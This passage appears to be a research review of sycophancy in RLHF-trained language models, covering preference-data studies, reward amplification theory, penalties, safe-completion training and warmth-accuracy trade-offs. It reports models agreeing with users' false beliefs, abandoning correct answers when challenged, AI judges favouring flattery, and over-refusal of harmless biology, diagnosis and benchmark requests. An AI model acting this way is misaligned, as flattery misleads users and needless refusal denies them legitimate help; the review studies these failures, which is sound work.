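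"Sycophancy" is a strong word for the 2025 result, because the differences appeared only in the two measures of wording and not in the two measures of substance. Answer B, the kind but questioning one, could count as validating under a loose reading. The analysis didn't include ELEPHANT's fifth measure, whether an answer tells users that they did nothing wrong, which separates A from B. The comparison also didn't adjust for length or general quality. The answers in PRISM came from 21 different models, and a better model may be both warmer and more useful.

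The features that Movva and colleagues found give a mixed picture of warmth. Changes are in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement or anecdotes in place of practical guidance | Reddit | +10 |
| General emotional support in place of practical advice | PRISM | +7 |
| Substantive advice in place of brief, enthusiastic affirmation | HH-RLHF | +6 |
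| Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
| Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | Community Alignment | −5 |

Only 40 of the 72 features in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Reddit were statistically significant predictors of choices, so the smaller figures from those datasets are uncertain. The table is still evidence against a general rule that raters prefer warmer answers. Raters in Community Alignment liked optimism but marked down answers that dwelt on feelings, perhaps because many of their questions were about topics like travel or clothes.

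The Reddit data is unusual because people wrote the answers and readers chose the winners by upvoting. These readers favoured answers that were critical and stressed bad consequences, while raters in Community Alignment disliked both traits. Most people who vote on a Reddit comment are bystanders, so they aren't affected when it gives someone else bad news.

In the other datasets, models wrote both answers, which limits what a comparison can reveal. Cheng and colleagues found that models gave emotional validation in 76% of their answers to personal questions, compared with 22% of people's answers to the same questions. A rater choosing between two models' answers will often find both validating and will rarely see the blunt reply a person might have written.

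### Length, formatting and confidence

Raters reward some qualities that few instructions ask for. Longer answers win so often in many datasets that Movva and colleagues adjusted for length before looking at anything else. Formatting matters even after that adjustment. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered it by 48 points, the largest drop in that dataset, though the researchers estimate that 18% of its raters prefer paragraphs.

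Raters usually reward confidence as well. Cautious, noncommittal framing lost 21 points on Chatbot Arena, and giving advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question gained 7 in HH-RLHF. An answer to the wedding question that first asked what the sister had said about the trip would be at a disadvantage in HH-RLHF, even though good advice may depend on the reply. PRISM's raters, however, marked down firm opinions by 8 points and preferred a balanced discussion.

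### Whether the feature itself wins

A feature can predict which answer wins without being the reason raters chose it. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described their politics as centre or left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found answers that brought up sustainability unprompted, for instance in a reply to someone who wanted ideas for formal clothes. Raters were probably penalising irrelevance. Movva and colleagues don't claim that their features cause people's choices, but they point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it influenced the raters. A reward model trained on these votes might give lower scores to answers about sustainability even when the user has asked about it.

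The studies differ in how well they control for such proxies. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for all the other qualities on their list, including truthfulness. Movva and colleagues adjusted only for length, and embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Cheng and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues used unadjusted rates in their main comparisons, though the latter removed one important source of confounding by splitting theirs by validity.

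Rewriting an answer to change one quality is a more direct test. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add a quality, such as length, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, with 100 questions per quality.

People preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. But in a sample of ordinary training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon on its own puts people off, so in ordinary data it probably accompanies something they value, such as expertise. The researchers suggest another possibility, that people notice jargon more when it is the only difference. People also usually rejected the padded version, which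 suggests that when longer answers win elsewhere, it is often because of what the extra words contain.

The same pairs show where reward models differ from people. Four reward models, all trained on one large preference dataset, scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time and the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time. They scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. Three of the researchers served as the human raters for vagueness because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Reward models and people both strongly favored lists and headings, to about the same degree.

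The results for flattery were different. The researchers wrote 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy, and made the answers more agreeable, but not excessively so. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time and reward models slightly less often, so there is no sign here that reward models exaggerate a human taste for flattery. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they picked the agreeable version 75% to 85% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but the result matters because AI judges now do much of the rating.

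The human figure for flattery is uncertain. After dropping ties and split votes, the researchers had 85 pairs left, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. They report 74.1% agreement between raters, on a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three raters voting at random would score about 75%. The result is consistent with some raters liking mild flattery and others disliking it.

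### How much preference data can explain

Even if preference data does favor agreement, that may not be the main reason that models agree too much. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three openly documented models. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

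The pattern is clearest on the ELEPHANT test, where the three models scored between 41% and 53% before learning from example answers and between 75% and 84% afterwards. Preference training then changed each model's score by 4 points or less. Sharma and colleagues had found some earlier evidence of this in Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, though some forms of sycophancy increased during it.

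Yang and colleagues studied small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a company that applies more optimization pressure could get a different result. Human preferences may also have shaped the example answers. Developers often take these from existing chat models, which have already had preference training, so a new model can learn an older model's tendency to agree before its own preference training begins.

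## How training turns a small preference for agreement into a large one

Yang and colleagues found that preference training made some open models more sycophantic and others less. Shapira and colleagues derive the condition that determines which outcome occurs. They first take a reward model as given and work out how training against it changes the chat model. They then trace the reward model's scores back to the raters' votes.

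### Reweighting the starting model

RLHF maximizes average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the chat model could represent any set of probabilities and training ran to completion, the result would be:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z_\beta$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Training can therefore only shift probability between answers that the starting model could already give.

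Suppose the user in the wedding case was wrong to skip the wedding, since the theory counts only agreement with a false belief as sycophancy. The starting model agrees with the user in 40% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 0.62 more than every correcting one, which is the gap a 65–35 vote produces. The starting odds of agreement are 40 to 60, or 0.67. With $\beta = 2$, training multiplies these odds by $e^{1.24}$, or about 3.46, which raises them to 2.30, so the trained model agrees about 70% of the time.

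The number $e^{0.62}$ is the raters' odds, 65 to 35. Each extra unit of $\beta$ multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by the raters' odds, so a modest majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the model's answers. The table shows the share of answers that agree for illustrative values of $\beta$. A 56–44 split is about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single quality of an answer.

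| Optimization pressure ($\beta$) | Raters split 56–44 | Raters split 65–35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 46% | 55% |
| 2 | 52% | 70% |
| 5 | 69% | 94% |
| 10 | 88% | over 99% |

Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers any behaviour $g$ that one can measure in an answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_\beta}$$

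Since $Z_\beta$ is always positive, a behaviour such as agreement, length or hedging becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreement, the rate changes by $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z_\beta$, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. In the wedding example, if correcting answers score 0, agreement rises by $0.24 \times 2.46 / 1.98$, or 30 percentage points.

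Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training adds little agreement when the starting model almost never agrees. With the same scores and pressure, a starting rate of 1% would rise only to about 3%.

A second theorem shows that picking the highest-scoring of $N$ answers gives each answer a weight of $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. With four draws, the best answer has a weight of 4 and a median answer 0.5. In the wedding case, the system shows a correcting answer only if all four draws are correcting, which happens $0.6^4$ or 13% of the time, so agreement rises to 87%. Even a score gap of 0.01 would give the same result, provided that every agreeing answer scored above every correcting one.

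### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Real answers in each group have a range of scores. Under weak pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so training amplifies agreement if agreeing answers have a higher mean score than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two means the mean reward gap.

To find out when raters' votes produce such a gap, they look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For the Bradley–Terry model, their statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

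$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting model. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' preferences exactly and there is unlimited data, $B$ equals the mean reward gap.

An average of log-odds can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers about the wedding offer ordinary reassurance, and each beats any correcting answer 60% of the time. The other tenth also insult the sister and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for the reassuring answers and −4.60 for the insulting ones, so $B$ is about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any majority below 100%.

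This example matters only under very weak pressure. As $\beta$ grows, the reassuring answers replace the insulting ones. At $\beta = 1$, agreement has risen from 40% to 47% despite the negative mean gap.

Under strong training pressure, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. In another of the paper's examples, every agreeing answer scores 1, one correction in ten scores 5, and the other corrections score 0. Agreeing answers still win about 66% of comparisons and have the higher average score. Starting from 40%, agreement rises to 41% under light training ($\beta = 0.1$) but falls to 10% under heavy training ($\beta = 1$), which strongly favors the few excellent corrections. The reverse can also happen. If one agreeing answer in ten scores very high and the rest score poorly, light training reduces sycophancy but heavy training raises it to 79%, an increase that a developer who checked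 only a lightly trained model would miss.

The Bradley–Terry formula may also fit the votes badly, for instance if raters prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X. In the paper's four-answer example, $B$ is positive (0.32) but the fitted scores favour correction. A large enough $B$ still guarantees a positive mean gap. For example, if all real and predicted win rates on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a $B$ of 0.62 is enough as long as the formula's average error is below about 5.6 percentage points.

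### A penalty that cancels the rise

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies the total weight of the agreeing answers by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the trained model's odds of agreement become:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{e^{-\beta\lambda}\, m_1}{m_0}$$

The odds return to their starting value when $e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1 = m_0$. Solving for $\lambda$, and applying no penalty when training would already reduce agreement, gives:

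$$\lambda^\star = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the wedding case the penalty is $1.24/2$, or 0.62, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. Among models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalized one is closest, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. It keeps whatever else the model learned in training about good answers, including which agreeing answers are better. Since calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement across prompts steady.

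The penalty only prevents agreement from increasing. A model that already agrees with most mistaken users after learning from example answers, as Yang and colleagues' models did on some tests, would continue to do so. The formula also doesn't apply to picking the best of several answers. With four answers to pick from, any penalty below 0.62 leaves agreement at 87%, and any higher penalty reduces it to under 3%.

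Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a detector of agreement, and training can exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by favouring soft endorsements that it classifies as neutral. Someone also has to know that the user is wrong. That is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for the wedding, where a penalty on all agreement would also penalize correctly telling a user that they did nothing wrong.

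### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with a user's opinion added. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. In others, the user challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to correct it. The researchers scored all 128 with public reward models that had 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

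The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, and the theory predicts that training would make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

In a second test of both predictions, the researchers sorted the prompts by the direction of the gap, then used a different model to draw several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Across the full set of prompts, this second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This is compatible with the reward favouring agreement on a minority of prompts, because a count of prompts doesn't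 reflect the size of each gap.

The second test used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to choose the answers. It therefore shows that a gap measured on specially instructed answers carries over to ordinary ones, but not that raters' votes caused the gap. Neither test measured $B$ from human votes.

The gap may also partly reflect style. Agreeing answers were not allowed to hint that the user could be wrong, so they may sound more confident, and raters often reward confidence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also have no right answer. In one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue. The companies' own reward models are often larger and trained on private data, so their rate could be higher or lower than 30% to 40%.

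### Whether the bias has to come from the votes

In the second part of the theory, agreement is rewarded because raters prefer it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case where sycophancy grew even though the preferences didn't favour agreement. They studied OLMo 3, an open model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They took 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly and objected to each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

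The training pairs came from AI models, with no human raters. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers agreed with the user's position, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time, so the data strongly favoured correction in these pairs.

Blank and colleagues trace the increase in sycophancy to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training with the chosen and rejected labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%. The trained model seems to have learned the large model's general behavior, including giving way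 to objections, even though the training pairs rarely showed this.

This doesn't contradict the first theorem, which holds for whatever reward the training implicitly follows. But it means developers can't rule out amplification by checking that the chosen answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. However, only 4% of the conversations in the dataset had more than one turn, so the judge mostly measured agreement with a user's opening message, while the test measured whether the model gave way to an objection.

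Deferring to a claim in the prompt and dropping a correct answer when challenged may be two separate behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. The models already deferred to claims in the prompt before any post-training. They rarely dropped a correct answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" until they had been trained on example answers. DPO then made this second behaviour more common in OLMo 2 and less common in Tülu 3.

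Their results also complicate Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that a model confident in its own knowledge is protected from amplification. Post-training made models much more confident in their first answers. Yet when the user objected by naming a different answer, the post-trained versions of OLMo 2 gave up every one of the answers they had been most confident in.

Yang and colleagues found the kind of bias toward sycophancy that the theory requires. In all three of their model families, the chosen answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. This bias had little effect on test scores, perhaps because the models had seen 7 to 43 times as much training data in the earlier stage, when they learned from example answers.

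Experiments with AI judges have also found modest amplification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, and against paired rubrics that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the first group of rubrics. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

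### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. A rater may favour the answer that seems kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and reward the answer that confirms it. The second reason should be strongest when raters judge answers to their own prompts, because the user and the rater are then the same person. They therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than having someone else rate the answers. If they are right, the risk is especially high with thumbs-up data, which comes from users rating answers to their own prompts. OpenAI used such data in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

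The conjecture is plausible but untested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets, but raters wrote at least some of the messages in all three, so the comparison can't settle it. Their figures suggest that writing the prompt may matter less than having a personal stake in the answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who may have been asking about their own lives, favoured validation of invalid moral claims far more than HH-RLHF's paid raters did. Those raters also wrote their own messages, but they were playing the part of a user.

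*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) found that people who had used a model to summarize text rated it differently from third-party annotators. In a crossword task, users considered one model significantly more helpful than the others, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it on another. The researchers attribute this to fluent, confident misinformation that can seem helpful, which is a different problem from users liking answers that agree with them.

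A direct test would have the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger rate the same two answers. Even if the conjecture holds, using independent raters would reduce the bias but not eliminate it, because some would happen to share the user's misconception and others would still pick the kinder answer for the user's sake.

### When RLHF does raise welfare

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, starts from the same reweighting formula but assumes that the reward equals the true probability that an answer is acceptable, that the standard of acceptability stays fixed, and that a more acceptable answer is never worth less. Under these assumptions, RLHF never lowers expected welfare, however strong the pressure, because it always moves probability towards more acceptable answers.

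"Welfare" here means the value of the answers under whatever objective the system has. It matches the user's welfare only if "acceptable" means good for the user's life, which raters can't observe.

Gans also works through an example in which the reward is slightly wrong. A model has three possible answers, and the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that raters like. Flattery would be one such feature.

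| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The average acceptability starts at 0.74. Under the reweighting formula, it rises to 0.82 at $\beta = 10$, as the first answer displaces the second. It falls to 0.55 by $\beta = 200$ and approaches 0.4 at still higher values of $\beta$, because the model then gives the third answer almost every time. A developer who saw the early improvement might reasonably conclude that more training would help.

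The assumption of a fixed objective can fail too. One person who skipped a wedding may want comfort, while another wants help deciding whether to apologize. Gans proves that if users give different weight to qualities like these, and the best answer depends on that weighting, strong training on a single weighting does worse on average than choosing the best answer for each user after training. The comparison favors choosing after training because it assumes that this method always identifies what the user wants and finds the best answer. Where that method isn't practical, Gans recommends optimizing less strongly, which limits the damage from both a faulty reward and a changing objective.

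## Trade-offs between helpful, safe and supportive answers

A developer who wants answers to be helpful, safe and supportive has to turn three scores into one reward. The simplest way is a weighted average. Suppose raters score the three wedding answers from 1 to 5 on each quality. The last three columns give each answer's average with equal weights, with 50% of the weight on supportiveness, and with 80% on safety. In the last two cases, the other two qualities split the remaining weight equally.

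| Answer | Helpful | Safe | Supportive | Equal weights | Half on supportiveness | Most on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: says the choice was right | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.33 | **3.75** | 2.4 |
| B: kind, but raises the sister's feelings | 4 | 4 | 3 | **3.67** | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| C: suggests a counsellor | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.5 | **4.3** |

Each answer scores highest under one set of weights, even though the ratings stay the same. If the other two qualities split the remaining weight equally, A scores higher than B when supportiveness has more than 43% of the weight, and C scores higher than B when safety has more than two thirds.

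These scores are invented. Weights can only rank the answers available, and a better model might write one that is as warm as A and as fair to the sister as B. If that answer scored 4, 4 and 5, it would beat both under any weights that count all three qualities. So when training for one quality damages another, it is useful to test whether a different training method avoids the damage. If it does, the conflict came at least partly from the method.

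### Helpful against safe

Anthropic's early study of the conflict between helpfulness and safety, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting raters' choices on the other, meaning it systematically scored the answer raters rejected higher. This is probably because raters in the helpfulness data usually chose the answer that did what the user asked, which in the harmlessness data was often the harmful thing to do. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned to predict both kinds of choice, and larger ones depended less on the exact mixture.

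The conflict returned when the team trained chat models against these scores. Many early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, in effect giving everyone Answer C. Bai and colleagues blame this partly on how they collected the data. Their raters had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was easy to learn and already scored near the top for harmlessness, while helpfulness still had room to improve. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem. The researchers also planned to have raters pick the best reply instead, so that a model could learn to talk someone out of a harmful plan.

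Safe RLHF keeps the two qualities apart for longer. Dai and colleagues used their raters' separate rankings to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model also learned from the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so a cost above zero means that an answer is probably unsafe. Training combines the reward and the limit on average cost into a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\right]$$

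$J_R$ is average helpfulness, and $J_C$ is average harm plus a constant. $J_C$ must not exceed zero. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight training gives to harm. When the model's answers are too harmful, $\lambda$ rises and training penalizes harm more. Once the model is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness matters more again.

An alternative is to fix the weight on safety in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. The middle values, 1 and 2, did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. Asking raters for one overall preference also worked less well. Raters agreed with each other less often (62% of the time, compared with 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety), and the resulting model improved much less on harmlessness.

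After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers to the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points above the starting model for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo formula, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

The gains in both helpfulness and safety are less surprising because Alpaca-7B was weak to begin with and gave harmful answers about half the time. It could improve a lot on both before they came into conflict. The safety limit also applies only to the average answer, because a limit on every answer was too hard to enforce. Suppose a developer maximizes helpfulness in the wedding case and requires an average safety score of 4.5. The model can meet this by giving B to half of its users and C to the other half, regardless of who they are.

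### Safe completions

OpenAI's models long treated safety as a choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fails with two versions of a question about the electrical circuit for igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. Both versions were requests for the same information, but OpenAI's o3 gave full specifications for the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

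The alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer and not the request. In reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. With a weighted average, a very helpful answer can get a high reward even if it is dangerous, but multiplying the two scores gives any answer with a safety score of zero a reward of zero. Multiplying also gives a bare refusal a low reward. A refusal that scores 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness gets 0.1, while one that offers useful alternatives might get 0.6. For the wedding answers, multiplying the invented scores for helpfulness and safety gives 6 for A, 16 for B and 5 for C.

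An answer can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's "underlying well-being and goals" with a well-reasoned refusal and relevant alternatives. The second way brings something like user welfare into the reward, although the reward model still receives only the prompt and the answer.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse requests that sought or closely resembled "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new one, it should consider whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so it can give a general overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm.

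Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. One evaluation used 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, and three to five people judged each pair of answers.

| Judgement by human reviewers | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety (share of ratings that were safe) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
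| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, which matters because an automatic grader that applies a new policy could favour the model trained on it. They also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh helpfulness and safety together. The controlled comparison is good evidence that refusal training had reduced helpfulness for little or no gain in safety.

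Helpfulness, as scored by an automatic grader, rose most on prompts with harmful intent, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1 by definition, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. Someone who wanted to commit fraud may not find the higher-scoring answer, such as a paragraph on lawful ways to earn money, more helpful. Safety on illicit requests with harmful intent fell slightly in the controlled comparison, though the mistakes tended to be less severe.

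Such answers proved hard to get right in a later test, *OpenSafeIntent*. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 115 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. They scored unsafe answers as zero and safe ones from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a malicious request leaves little room for safe help.

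Much of the rest came from unsafe answers rather than unhelpful ones. When a model stayed safe on both the benign and the ambiguous version of a task, its score dropped by only 0.04 between them. Those may be the easier tasks, but the result suggests that models can stay safe without losing much of their score. The model's strategy for staying safe made a large difference. When it kept to the risky topic but left out the details, 58% of its answers were still unsafe, compared with 19% when it first recast the request as a safer task and then answered that task concretely.

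Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. Across five phrasings of the same ambiguous request, models gave only safe answers in 53% of cases, only unsafe answers in 21%, and a mix in the rest. The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and its harm ratings on ambiguous requests differed from the human average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3.

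### Refusing harmless requests

The downside of safety training is easiest to see in over-refusal, when a model turns down a harmless request because it looks dangerous. *UpSafe°C (2025)* compares the same model before and after two kinds of safety training, using 1,000 harmless prompts chosen to be difficult from a test called OR-Bench. The original model refused 26% outright. Training it to imitate safe answers raised this to 40%, while the paper's own method raised it to 30%. The paper's method also raised partial refusals from 2% to 10%. These were typically over 2,000 characters long, compared with 48 for a full refusal, so some may still have helped the user.

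Recent models refuse much less on the older tests of this kind, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models (2026)* describes as close to saturated. But on the hard part of OR-Bench, the same study found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed to answer almost a quarter of the prompts. The model itself refused 6.2%, and a separate classifier, which screens requests before or while the model answers, blocked another 17.4%.

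Safety refusals can make a model much less helpful in biology. In *RefusalBench (2026)*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign research prompts in the standard version of the test, though this comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of all the prompts, including the riskier ones. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems (2026)*, nearly every question in a test of rare-disease diagnosis triggered a block on Claude Fable 5, so a doctor or patient with a real question of this kind would have got an empty reply. Three other models, two of them also from Anthropic, refused none of the questions.

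Newer versions may be less restrictive. On *GlobeBench (2026)*, a test of how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of items and its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 41%. These rates are still weak evidence of what human raters reward, because refusals can also come from a filter placed in front of the model. A strict filter can undo the benefits of training on a better reward, and retraining the model on new preferences won't change what the filter blocks.

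### Supportive against accurate

Supportiveness seems easier to combine with other qualities, because a model can state the same facts in a warm or a cold tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training can change a model's tone without changing the facts it gives. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, following a 2025 preprint titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

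The researchers took 3,667 answers from real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: GPT-4o itself, two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They asked the original and the warm models questions with known answers. Some questions included a personal remark, such as the user saying they felt sad, or a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

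| Questions | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four tests, adjusted average | 7.4 |
| With a remark that the user is sad | 11.9 |
| With a remark that admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| With a wrong belief | 11 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

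The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test, so an extra 7 points is a large increase. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which seem to describe the worse cases rather than the average. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the team works, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label it a hoax, but a warm model might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

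Several checks point to warmth as the cause:

- **General ability:** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length:** Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for this only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
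- **Training in itself:** The researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same answers. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **Instructions without training:** Simply telling three of the models to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently.

The cold models are the most convincing control because they used the same conversations and the same kind of training. Cold answers may differ from warm ones in other ways, such as being more concise, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of warmth.

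The rewritten answers were supposed to be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues checked only a sample of 50, but if the rest were similar, the models were trained on thousands of warm, accurate answers and still became less accurate. They suggest that in human writing, warmth often goes together with not contradicting people, so a model that learns to sound warm also learns to avoid contradicting them. If so, the models became less accurate because of what they inferred from the examples, and answers can still be both warm and accurate.

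Ibrahim and colleagues propose that rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement such as skilled therapists' replies, might avoid the problem, but they don't test either method. Companies use more elaborate training than the study did, so their models may lose less accuracy. The result probably applies best to small developers who make a companion app by training an existing model on friendly conversations.

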